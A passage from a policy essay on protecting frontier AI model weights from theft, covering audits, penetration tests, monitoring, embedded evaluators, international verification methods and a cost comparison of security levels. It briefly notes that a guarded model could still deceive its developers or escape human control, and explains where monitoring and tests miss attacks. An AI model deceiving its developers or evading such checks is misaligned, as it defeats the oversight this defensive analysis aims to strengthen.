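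The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025. The code asks them to name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state, and to strengthen their protection as their models become more capable. After a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, companies should file a first report within five days. The code covers attackers similar to those at SL3, but it doesn't set a RAND level, and it leaves companies a good deal of discretion over defending against states.

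In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the three state laws as transparency measures. He argued in June that AI had outgrown them. He wants developers of advanced AI to meet strong security standards for their weights and to test their defences regularly. He compares his proposed system to aviation, where a regulator can ground unsafe aircraft. In his November essay, he adds that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

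### What only governments can supply

A legal minimum can make a company spend more on security, but some of what it needs is not for sale. Nevo's IFP proposal for a national sprint would have the White House coordinate two to three years of work so that the United States could protect AI systems at SL5 if necessary.

A company can see attacks on its own network, but an intelligence agency may also know what a foreign service is planning and which software flaws it is exploiting. Nevo wants intelligence agencies to collect information on threats to AI systems, and wants security clearances sped up so that company staff can receive it. Nevo also wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. Commercial testers cannot fully imitate a state, so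 this may be the only realistic way to test defenses against one.

Governments can also vet people more thoroughly than companies. An employer cannot search intelligence files, and employment law limits what it may ask. Nevo suggests new screening procedures and, if necessary, exceptions in employment law, citing the nuclear industry's rules as a precedent. The details of the screening rules would determine how many foreign researchers a developer could keep.

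Secure sites take the longest to build. The government would begin with a study and then build small pilot sites that could run models but not pretrain them. Developers could move a model to these sites in an emergency if they discovered only after training that it was dangerous, which would partly make up for the main weakness of a capability test. Full-scale data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories.

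Like the SL5 Task Force, Nevo wants to prepare for SL5 without requiring anyone to use it immediately. People who want to develop AI quickly get protection that doesn't slow current training, and supporters of a pause get somewhere to keep existing models during it. Skeptics can support the study and pilot sites and wait before paying for more. Nevo considers each measure worth taking on its own, so the early steps don't depend on Congress financing the whole programme.

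Even if government-owned sites are secure, an agency that controls the only buildings where a company may run its best model has great power over that company, and could use that power to favour one developer over another. Written rules for access would reduce that danger, as would allowing private sites that meet the same standard.

### Who should pay

Nevo gives two reasons why companies will spend too little on security if left alone. First, they bear only part of the harm from a breach. For example, a foreign state might plant a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in wartime, which would not harm the company in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security while its competitors don't is at a disadvantage.

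Both reasons support making developers pay to meet a common minimum security standard. They profit from the models, and if they all have to meet the standard, none falls behind its domestic rivals. Liability can add to the pressure on developers. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. Liability could work when criminals use stolen weights in an attack that investigators can trace. It is much less useful when a state steals a model in secret, because there may be no identifiable victim to sue.

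It is harder to decide who should pay for protection against the strongest states. Owners of American nuclear power stations pay for their own guards, but the rules don't require them to defend against an attack by an enemy of the United States, because that is the government's job. By the same reasoning, developers would pay for everything up to SL3 and much of SL4, while taxpayers would cover intelligence, research on secure chips and other work that benefits every company. But developers have a weaker case for public help than power station owners, because their own decisions make them more attractive targets every six months.

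The government could build the secure data centres and rent them to developers. If one cost $30 billion and lasted ten years, five developers sharing it would each pay $600 million a year, before running costs and interest. The government would bear the loss if no developer needed the site.

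## Checking that the protection works

Anyone can test whether a model answers questions well, but it is much harder for outsiders to find out whether its weights are safe. If no theft is reported for a year, the defences may be good, or a theft may have gone unnoticed.

How reassuring a quiet year is depends on how likely the developer was to notice a theft. Let p be the chance of a theft during the year and d the chance that the developer would detect one. If no alarm has gone off by the end of the year, the chance that a theft happened anyway is

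p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 20 per cent. If the developer would detect nine thefts in ten, a year with no detected theft reduces the chance that one occurred to about 2 per cent. If it would detect only one in ten, which may be realistic for thefts by the strongest states, the chance is still 18 per cent.

Publishing a developer's defences in full would help thieves as much as the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as one reason for keeping some safety information private. Outsiders therefore have to rely on people who have inspected the defences or tried to break through them.

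### Policies, audits and break-in tests

A written policy is the weakest evidence that protection works, because it describes only what a company intends to do. It at least gives critics something definite to object to. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while others have made no public commitment.

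A compliance audit checks whether the developer does what a policy or standard requires. The auditor might list every account that can copy the weights, or ask one engineer to try to approve a sensitive change alone. Such an audit could settle questions that outsiders now argue about, such as whether OpenAI and Anthropic have reached SL3. But a developer can have every required control and still have a weakness that the standard's writers never thought of.

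*AI Security Priorities* points out that auditors have no agreed procedures for AI security. It calls for research into whether different auditors would reach the same verdict, and whether companies that score well have fewer incidents. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments, so they have an interest in more assessments being done. Here, though, they acknowledge that little is known about how valuable those assessments are.

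Audits also differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. It describes the first as the best of current practice and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. Current audits are therefore better at detecting carelessness than deliberate deception. An audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems, which is a drawback of annual audits like those Illinois will require.

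In a penetration test, specialists try to break in, usually for days or weeks and within agreed limits. If they succeed, they prove that a route exists, as Hacktron did at OpenAI without being hired to. The developer learns much less from a failed attempt, partly because the agreed limits, which a thief would ignore, may rule out bribing an employee or attacking the company's cloud provider.

*AI Security Priorities* also recommends purple-teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together. The defenders find out immediately which attacks they missed, so the exercise gives some idea of d as well as of how hard it is to get in.

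### What ten failed attacks prove

The most demanding test is a long exercise by a team with a state's resources. *AI Security Priorities* predicts that government testers will do this better than commercial ones because they can draw on intelligence about real attackers. Nevo proposes that American agencies test important AI systems every three months.

Suppose ten independent exercises all fail to reach the weights. If each had a chance p of success, the chance of ten failures in a row would be (1 − p)¹⁰. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

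(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26 per cent

Even if ten test attacks in a row fail, the true success rate could still be one in four, though it may be far lower. Ruling out a rate above 2 per cent would take 149 failures in a row, or about 37 years of quarterly exercises.

Even the 26 per cent bound holds only if the exercises are independent. If the same team tries the same ideas every time, ten failures may provide little more evidence than one, and the bound after a single failure is 95 per cent.

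The bound also applies only to attackers like the testers. An American government team will not threaten an engineer's relatives, and it may not know about a flaw that another country has been saving for an important target. The team has a deadline, while a foreign intelligence service can keep an agent in a company for years.

The pace of development affects how much evidence a developer can collect. The table assumes that the agencies run one exercise every three months and that each new model changes the developer's systems so much that earlier results no longer count.

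| | Race, 6-month cycle | Pacing, 12-month cycle | Two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises before the system changes | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Upper bound on the success rate if all fail | 78% | 53% | 31% |

The assumption is too strict, because some defences will stay the same from one model to the next. But a racing developer will usually know less about its own security than one that has stopped. This is a problem for supporters of a pause, who need the security in place before the pause begins but will get the best evidence that it works only afterwards.

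Attack exercises are still worth running, mainly because a successful attack shows the developer a route to close.

### Monitoring between the tests

A test covers the system only as it was on the day of the test. A week later, someone may have created a new account, missed an update or opened a connection for a repair. Continuous monitoring looks for these changes. For example, software can check every hour who can copy the weights and whether the egress limit is still in place. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when such a change undermines them.

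People can also monitor continuously. *AI Security Priorities* offers the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model, because the agency stations at least two inspectors full-time at every working reactor site.

Monitoring combined with regular exercises gives the strongest available evidence that the protection works, but monitoring can detect only what its designers thought to look for, and an intruder who controls the logs can make everything look normal. A developer can measure part of this weakness by staging thefts. A trusted team copies a dummy file as large as the real weights, without warning the people on duty, and checks whether they notice.

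The earlier arithmetic also applies to staged thefts. If the staff catch ten out of ten, they might still be missing up to 26 per cent of such thefts. But a staged theft is much cheaper than a state-level exercise, so a developer can run hundreds. If the staff catch all of 300, the upper bound on the share they miss falls to about 1 per cent, but only for the kinds of theft the developer staged.

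### Evaluators inside the company

Someone independent has to see all this evidence and report on it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes how outside testers depend on companies to volunteer access, which gives the testers a reason to stay on good terms with them. Testers have also tended to see a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It is also too late for weight security, because by then the training snapshots have been on the developer's servers for months.

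Embedded evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having them, comparing them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. In October the company let in a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

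These terms are a clear improvement on METR's previous arrangement, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it redacted nothing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had better access for this assessment, but the access came with redactions. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped other developers. A METR report on weight security would probably lose even more, since the most informative evidence would also be the most useful to a thief. Readers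 would have to take its conclusions largely on trust.

Weight security is probably outside the evaluators' remit. Amodei gives them three jobs: checking that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess alignment. The first could cover weight security, because Anthropic has made commitments about it. But the company encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists testing models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards, but does not mention protecting the weights.

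Anthropic could fix this by adding weight security to the remit and bringing in people who know about espionage as well as AI. Now is a good time to do so, because the company acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Money should not be an obstacle, since Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

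Evaluators are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and in May they probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Each evaluator with the same access as an employee is another person a spy could approach. Security evaluators can do most of their work without access to the weights, because they mainly need lists of permissions, logs and test results.

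The company should also be careful about how much of the verdict becomes public. If evaluators announced that one developer was at SL2 and its rivals at SL3, they would show thieves which developer was easiest to steal from. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, regulators, and publishing a summary. The summary could confirm only that a company meets the legal minimum, and regulators could deal with a company that doesn't before anyone names it publicly.

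### Checking a rival country

A company can choose its evaluators and sue them if they leak. The United States and China can't do the same with each other's inspectors, but an agreement to pace or pause AI would require each to know what the other was doing in its data centres.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows how intrusive this could be. Its draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, because nobody has a reliable way to check their use remotely. Scher and colleagues accept that this access might leak sensitive information.

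This conflicts with weight security, because SL5 keeps foreign agents away from the machines and the agreement would let some of them stand next to the racks as inspectors. An inspector could plant a device or study the building for a later break-in. But if a country keeps inspectors out to protect its weights, its rival has no reason to believe training has stopped.

Verification can't replace weight security either. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, have

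16 × 80 gigabytes = 1,280 gigabytes

of memory between them. At one byte per weight, the trillion-weight example model takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A thief could therefore run a stolen frontier model on a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring.

A pause should be easier to verify than pacing. Under a pause, inspectors mainly have to check that no large training run is happening. Frontier training needs fast connections between thousands of chips, so one option is to install network equipment that keeps those connections too slow for such training. Inspectors could check the equipment without seeing any model, and the slow connections would also delay anyone trying to steal the weights. Under pacing, some large training runs are allowed, so inspectors have to measure how much training each side does and perhaps what that training produces, which requires them to get closer to the weights.

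### Verifying without seeing the weights

Researchers have proposed several ways for a country to prove what its chips are doing while keeping the models secret.

One way to check is attestation, the signed proof described earlier. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) applies it to audits in which the developer wants to hide its model and the auditor wants to hide its test questions. The model and the questions both go into a protected enclave, and each side checks the chip's signature for itself. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), this is nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but existing hardware may not be secure enough to use between countries.

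The main suppliers of these chips, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are American, so China would have to trust that the US government had not obtained the secret keys built into them. An American inspector would have the same worry about Chinese chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation on AI chips still needs research and development before governments can rely on it. Ordinary customers also have little access to it so far. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Nvidia offers confidential computing on its H100 and B200 chips, but none of the four AI vendors it examined offered it through their APIs.

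*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the traffic entering and leaving a data centre without needing a chip that both countries trust.

1. A gateway intercepts every data cable between the data centre and the outside world. It randomises the timing and technical labels of each message, where the operator might otherwise hide data.
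2. The gateway computes a hash of each message, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the contents, and sends it to the inspectors.
3. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that they are getting only hashes.
4. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the original messages that match them.
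5. A separate secure site reruns the computing work behind those messages and reports whether the results match. The inspectors never see the messages or the model.

The random numbers for the first step come from a protocol to which both sides contribute, so neither can choose them.

Sampling works much better here than in the break-in exercises because each check is cheap. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, the chance that 3,200 random checks catch at least one is

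1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

This is the same formula that gave 26 per cent for ten exercises, with 3,200 trials instead of ten.

The gateway could also improve weight security, because it sits where an egress limit belongs and removes some of the hidden channels a thief would use. But the secure site needs its own copy of the model to rerun the work, which gives thieves another target. The operator also has to store all its traffic for as long as the agreement requires, which creates more secrets to guard.

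The gateway stops the results of secret training from being sent out of the building, but it doesn't stop the training itself. A country could train a forbidden model and keep it there until the agreement collapsed. Somebody also has to watch the building to make sure no one carries out a drive or installs an unmonitored cable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would take a small team of engineers a few months, so governments could find out fairly cheaply whether the design works.

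Power use can provide another clue, because training a model and serving customers draw power in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from an Nvidia H200, taken to check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. One set of recordings it cites includes training hidden within a workload that was supposed to be serving customers. A sensor on the power supply doesn't have to read any data, though a very precise one might reveal more about the model than the operator would like. Results from one chip also don't show whether the method would work in a data centre whose operator is trying to disguise its power use.

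*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) surveys these and other methods, including zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof would let an operator show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. This would be close to ideal, but producing a proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself.

*AI Security Priorities* suggests that the tamper-resistant module it proposes for holding weights could also support an agreement. If the hardware allowed a model to run but not to be copied or trained further, a country could show an inspector the sealed module instead of the model.

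| Method | What the other country learns | Main danger to the weights | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors beside the chips | How many chips there are and roughly what they do | Inspectors can spy or tamper | Usable now |
| Attestation | Which approved code ran | Leaked chip keys or physical attacks | On sale, but not secure enough for rival states |
| Hashed network traffic | Whether declared work matches the traffic | A further copy at the site that reruns the work | A design |
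| Power measurements | Whether a chip seems to be training or serving | Precise readings might leak information | Measured on a chip in a laboratory |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a calculation was correct | Very little, if the mathematics holds | Research, too slow for frontier models |
| Sealed weight modules | That a model can run but not change | A flaw in the module | A concept |

All of these apply only to data centres that inspectors know about. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls undeclared sites a critical challenge and examines whether heat, sound or cameras could reveal one on the seabed. Scher and colleagues would look for hidden sites by tracking chips from the factory, monitoring power use, encouraging whistleblowers and using intelligence agencies. These methods don't expose weights, so countries could begin using them without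 first resolving the conflict over access.

IFP wants the United States to use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures before the two countries need them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that public research on those measures could serve as a guide for evaders. Publishing a company's defences has the same drawback. Governments can't keep much of the verification research secret, though, because each side has to understand a method before relying on it.

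If a pause began before the better methods were ready, inspectors would have to enter the facilities. Developers could reduce the danger by first wiping the weights from their training machines, which would not need them during the pause. The machines that serve customers would still need the weights, so inspectors there could check only the cables and power supply, and not the chips, if the other country accepted the weaker evidence.

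## Costs, objections and whether the case holds across the views

Nobody has published a detailed budget for protecting a frontier model from a determined state. The public figures are experts' guesses and cover different things, but they give some idea of which costs matter most and who would object to paying them.

### Money

In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but warned that the estimate was rough. Ladish previously worked on Anthropic's security team and runs Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. For a company that spends $30 billion a year, a third is $10 billion. The tens of billions of dollars in Nevo's proposal would cover shared data centres, and neither figure is precise enough to budget with.

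Developers already spend heavily on buildings, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes plans to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres. If the annual total is $300 billion, a $30 billion security programme would add 10% of one year's spending. IAPS adds that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way to get it, so each data centre built without it raises the eventual cost.

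SL4 should cost much less. RAND's benchmark is a security team of about 100 people. If each costs $1 million a year, including equipment, the team costs $100 million a year. Replacing outside software and rebuilding networks would add to that, but the team itself costs little compared with the models. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Brundage expected training runs to cost more than $1 billion soon.

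Idle chips are an easily forgotten expense. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that lost computing time makes it harder to decide when to contain an intrusion. Suppose a developer suspects an intruder in a group of 100,000 chips that would rent for $2 an hour each. Isolating them for a day costs

100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million

and the alarm may turn out to be false. Staff who have to justify that loss will be tempted to wait for better evidence, which gives a real thief more time.

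The companies seem unlikely to have reached the limit of what they can afford. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what AI companies say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity. Mehta reports that she told the Financial Times they should "be required to do a lot more".

### Hiring and research speed

A standard government background check can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). By some counts, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China, and many of them might never pass one. Brundage thinks frontier companies could not require a clearance for everyone, because they depend on so many people who are not American citizens. Others would leave rather than accept the working conditions. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's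 Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would sooner join a start-up than live in rural North Dakota.

Nevo replied in the same article that the strictest rules would apply only to the small groups that work directly on the frontier models. Thiergart and colleagues take this approach in their draft standard, which has five levels of sensitivity. People at the lowest level get basic checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. At the highest level, the company interviews them and their referees, monitors them intensively, and restricts the jobs they can take after they leave. The job restrictions may put off the people a company most wants to hire, since they have the most other offers.

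Brundage considers slower research a bigger drawback than the expense. If fewer people can use the weights or see one another's methods, fewer people can spot a mistake or suggest an improvement. Brundage argues that a company could not survive a measure that halved its research speed, though most measures do far less damage.

A rough calculation shows how much delay a racer should accept. Suppose new controls cut the chance of theft from 20 per cent a year to 5, and a theft would wipe out an eight-month lead. The controls then save

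0.15 × 8 = 1.2 months

of lead a year. A 10 per cent slowdown in research also costs 1.2 months a year, so a racer should accept anything up to that. A 50 per cent slowdown costs six months a year, and the racer should refuse it. Someone who wants the whole frontier to move more slowly would count much of the delay as a benefit, provided that rivals slowed down too.

Keeping out states may delay development far longer than this. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saw no plausible way to protect weights against state-backed programmes within about two years except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Karnofsky led the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy, but was giving a personal view. Anthropic's six-week delay, reported by CyberScoop, is for a much smaller improvement in security.

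The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks that, on the current path, developers probably won't reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. It hopes to change that by getting companies and governments to work together, which could also make SL5 cheaper to reach. Brundage proposes that governments and charities fund open-source software that lets employees use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. Many companies could then use the same well-tested design.

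A demanding standard can also waste effort. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy led it to concentrate on a few measures, especially egress limits, and perhaps to neglect duller improvements that would have protected much more than the weights. Expensive requirements also give a company a reason to avoid finding out that they apply. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this incentive as a reason for changing its policy, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

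### Choosing when people disagree about the harm

A developer or government has to choose a level of security while people disagree about how much harm a theft would do. It can compare the options using three methods from decision theory.

One option **dominates** another if it is at least as good on every view and better on at least one. If an option dominates all the others, people can agree on it without settling their other disagreements.

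A **robust** option does acceptably well on every view, even if it isn't the best on any of them. People still have to agree on what counts as acceptable.

An option's **regret** on a given view is how much worse it does than the best option available. The **minimax regret** rule picks the option whose largest regret across the views is smallest. It suits choosing on behalf of people who disagree, because it limits how far the choice can fall short of the best option on any of their views.

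The next example compares staying near SL3, reaching SL4 and a crash programme for SL5. All the numbers are invented.

| | Chance of theft | Cost of the security |
|---|---|---|
| Stay near SL3 | 50% | 0 |
| Reach SL4 | 20% | 5 |
| Crash programme for SL5 | 5% | 20 |

A theft costs 10 if it is only a commercial loss, 100 if it loses a race and 200 if it breaks a pause. The expected cost of an option is the chance of theft times the harm, plus the cost of the security. For SL4 in a race, that is

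0.2 × 100 + 5 = 25

The table gives the expected cost of each option, with its regret in brackets.

| | Commercial loss | Lost race | Broken pause | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near SL3 | 5 (0) | 50 (25) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Reach SL4 | 7 (2) | 25 (0) | 45 (15) | 15 |
| Crash programme for SL5 | 20.5 (15.5) | 25 (0) | 30 (0) | 15.5 |

No option dominates another. Staying near SL3 is best for someone who expects a commercial loss, the crash programme is best for a supporter of a pause, and a racer is indifferent between SL4 and the crash programme. SL4 and the crash programme are both robust if people can accept a regret of up to 20, but no option is robust if they can accept only 10.

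Minimax regret narrowly favours SL4. If the crash programme cost 19 instead of 20, its largest regret would fall to 14.5 and SL4's would rise to 16, so the rule would favour the crash programme. Since the best cost estimates for SL5 are guesses, the example cannot settle the choice between these two. The case against staying near SL3 is much clearer, because its largest regret is more than four times that of either alternative.

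The best option also depends on how much harm a theft does. On these figures, it is staying near SL3 if the harm is below about 17, SL4 if it is between 17 and 100, and the crash programme if it is above 100. Supporters of pacing need a lead to last longer than supporters of racing do, so they might put the harm between 100 and 200 and choose the crash programme.

People can exploit minimax regret because it ignores how likely each view is to be right, so one extreme view can decide the result. If somebody put the loss from a theft at 1,000, SL4's largest regret would rise to 135 and the crash programme would win easily, even if nobody else took that view seriously.

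Giving each view a probability avoids this problem. With equal probabilities, the expected costs are 51.7 for staying near SL3, 25.7 for SL4 and 25.2 for the crash programme, so the two stronger options are again almost equal. If the other two views share the remaining probability equally, staying near SL3 has the lowest expected cost only when the probability that a theft would be just a commercial loss is more than 95 per cent.

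Someone that sure has no reason of their own to want SL4. But SL4 costs them only 2 more than staying near SL3, while it saves a racer 25 and a supporter of a pause 55. The others could cover the extra cost and still be much better off.

### "States will get in anyway"

People whom Brundage calls "security doomers" think that a capable state will steal the weights whatever the developer does, or that stopping it would slow research too much to be worthwhile. They have plenty of evidence, including two thefts of information that the American government had strong reasons to protect. Ladish describes how China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, partly by breaking into less secure companies working on it. The fighter's intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion. Chinese hackers also took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including the forms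 on which applicants for security clearances list their debts and relationships.

Brundage agrees that much of a company's know-how will leak but thinks the weights are easier to guard, and compares them to the private keys that certify websites. Billions of people rely on those keys, and some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet the organisations that hold them routinely keep them safe. The aim is to make stealing a model cost more than building one.

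The comparison with keys is weaker for an AI model connected to the internet. Nevo told AI Frontiers that engineers have had decades to learn that a device can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. They have no such assurance about a connected model. Brundage's argument is therefore stronger for a model that stays inside the company than for one on sale to the public.

Imperfect security is still valuable because spies have limited resources. Ladish thinks the strongest states can break into almost any target but have to choose carefully, since each use of a secret software flaw may expose the flaw. Better security can lead a state to spend its effort elsewhere, or delay a theft until the model matters less.

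In the example, SL4 costs 5, so it pays for itself if it reduces the chance of theft by only 2.5 percentage points when a theft costs 200, or by 5 points when a theft costs 100. If a theft costs only 10, even perfect protection at that price would at best break even.

The crash programme has to achieve much more. If it left the chance of theft above 12.5 per cent, rather than at the assumed 5 per cent, SL4 would dominate it. These two rates would be hard to tell apart by testing, because even ten failed attacks in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 26 per cent.

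The objection that better security is futile would defeat the general case for it only if extra protection made almost no difference. The record of successful state attacks doesn't show that, because it leaves out attacks that failed and attacks that states decided not to try. But the objection gives a developer good reason to doubt an expensive promise of SL5 and to plan its response to a theft.

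### "Open-weight models are only months behind"

A thief has less reason to steal a model if an almost equally good one is about to become free. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in April. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by the end of September, the company had found similar hacking ability and weak safeguards in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.AI). *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (CBS News, 2026) cites researchers who say China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its gap with the United States.

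Good security at Anthropic therefore kept Mythos-class hacking out of criminals' reach for about half a year. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, explains why such delays tend to be temporary. Once a developer has shown that something is possible, it becomes cheaper for others to reproduce as chips and methods improve, until more people can afford it than the authorities can watch. The study looks mainly at measures such as export controls, but the same reasoning applies to guarding weights.

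A few months can still matter. With an eight-month gap and hacking ability that doubles every five months, which are IFP's estimates, the best secret model is about

2^(8/5) ≈ 3 times

as capable at hacking as the best public one. Software companies can use those months to repair the flaws that the secret model finds. Sytsma also recommends using the time to control whatever else an attacker needs to do harm. For a biological weapon, that might include DNA made to order. Such things may stay scarce after the models no longer are.

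The objection is weaker when the thief is a state. A state that wants to overtake the United States gains little from a model its rivals can also download. In its July statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argued that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Such a project could start from a stolen frontier model.

The pace of development also affects how long a stolen model stays ahead of open-weight models. In a race, open-weight models keep catching up with whatever has been stolen. If a pause covers open-weight models too, the newest models keep their lead for as long as it lasts. If it doesn't, open-weight models will probably catch up with the guarded models within a year.

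To test the objection in the example, suppose that open-weight models halve the harm of every theft, to 5, 50 and 100.

| | Commercial loss | Lost race | Broken pause | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near SL3 | 2.5 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Reach SL4 | 6 | 15 | 25 | 3.5 |
| Crash programme for SL5 | 20.3 | 22.5 | 25 | 17.8 |

SL4 is now clearly the best choice by minimax regret, and the case for the crash programme is much weaker. The harm would have to fall by about 84 per cent before staying near SL3 became the best choice. Open-weight models therefore reduce how much security is worth buying, but they defeat the general case for stronger security only if the public models are nearly as good as the secret ones.

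### "Secrecy gives a few people too much power"

The controls that keep spies out can also prevent everyone else from knowing what an AI company is doing. At SL5, a few vetted people would handle the most capable models on an isolated network, and most of their colleagues would not know exactly what they were doing. If the company's leaders used a model to manipulate an election or hid a dangerous test result, fewer employees would be able to notice. Those who did might face restrictions on what they could say and where they could work next.

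Ladish acknowledges that government help carries risks. A state that guards the only buildings where the best models can run might use those models to watch or threaten its own citizens. Someone who fears this more than foreign spies may prefer weak security, so that no single group can keep the technology to itself.

Theft is a poor way to spread power, though. The thieves most likely to succeed are intelligence agencies and large criminal groups, and those best able to use a stolen model already have plenty of chips. Ordinary citizens would gain very little. Anyone who wants to share the technology more widely would do better to argue for open publication of models that are safe to publish.

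Some security controls also restrict the people in charge. If nobody can copy the weights on their own or erase the record of having used them, the chief executive can't either. For this to work, the rules have to cover misuse as well as theft. A system that stops a leader from removing a model may still let that leader give it any task, unless a second person has to approve sensitive work and someone independent can read the logs.

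A company can show outsiders how it behaves without revealing information that would help them steal from it. For example, it can publish what its models can do, who may use them and what has gone wrong, while keeping the layout of its network secret. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has invited in are an early attempt at this kind of openness, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has since encouraged similar steps across the industry.

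In the example, suppose that a crash programme without outside checks has a 10 per cent chance of leading to an abuse of power that costs 200. That adds 20 to the programme's expected cost on every view, raising it to 40.5, 45 and 50. SL4, at 7, 25 and 45, now has a lower cost than the crash programme on every view. A supporter of SL5 therefore needs to include independent oversight in the plan from the beginning.

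This objection counts heavily against secrecy without accountability, but hardly at all against egress limits, two-person approval or better locks, so it should change the kind of security a developer wants.

### "Good security will license faster development"

Harjas argues that companies should hold back until they are secure against states. A company that reached that level of security could then claim that it may develop AI as fast as it likes. Security is easier to finish than alignment, because engineers already know roughly what to build. So people who worry that an advanced model will escape human control could, by supporting better security, help remove one of the strongest practical reasons for slowing down.

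Governments might react the same way. A politician who hears that the weights are secure may conclude that the models are safe, but a perfectly guarded model can still deceive its developers or help customers do harm.

Poor security can speed up development too. Theft adds a competitor, and the victim then has to hurry to stay ahead. Ladish also expects that anyone willing to steal a model would be less careful with it than the developer that made it. Better security could therefore speed up dangerous development or slow it down, depending on how companies and governments respond, and no source gives good evidence on which response is more likely.

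This uncertainty can overturn the example for someone who fears an extreme catastrophe. The crash programme beats staying near SL3 by 70 if theft breaks a pause. Suppose the loss of human control would cost 10,000 on the same scale. If the programme increased the chance of that by 0.7 percentage points by encouraging faster development, the extra cost would be

0.007 × 10,000 = 70

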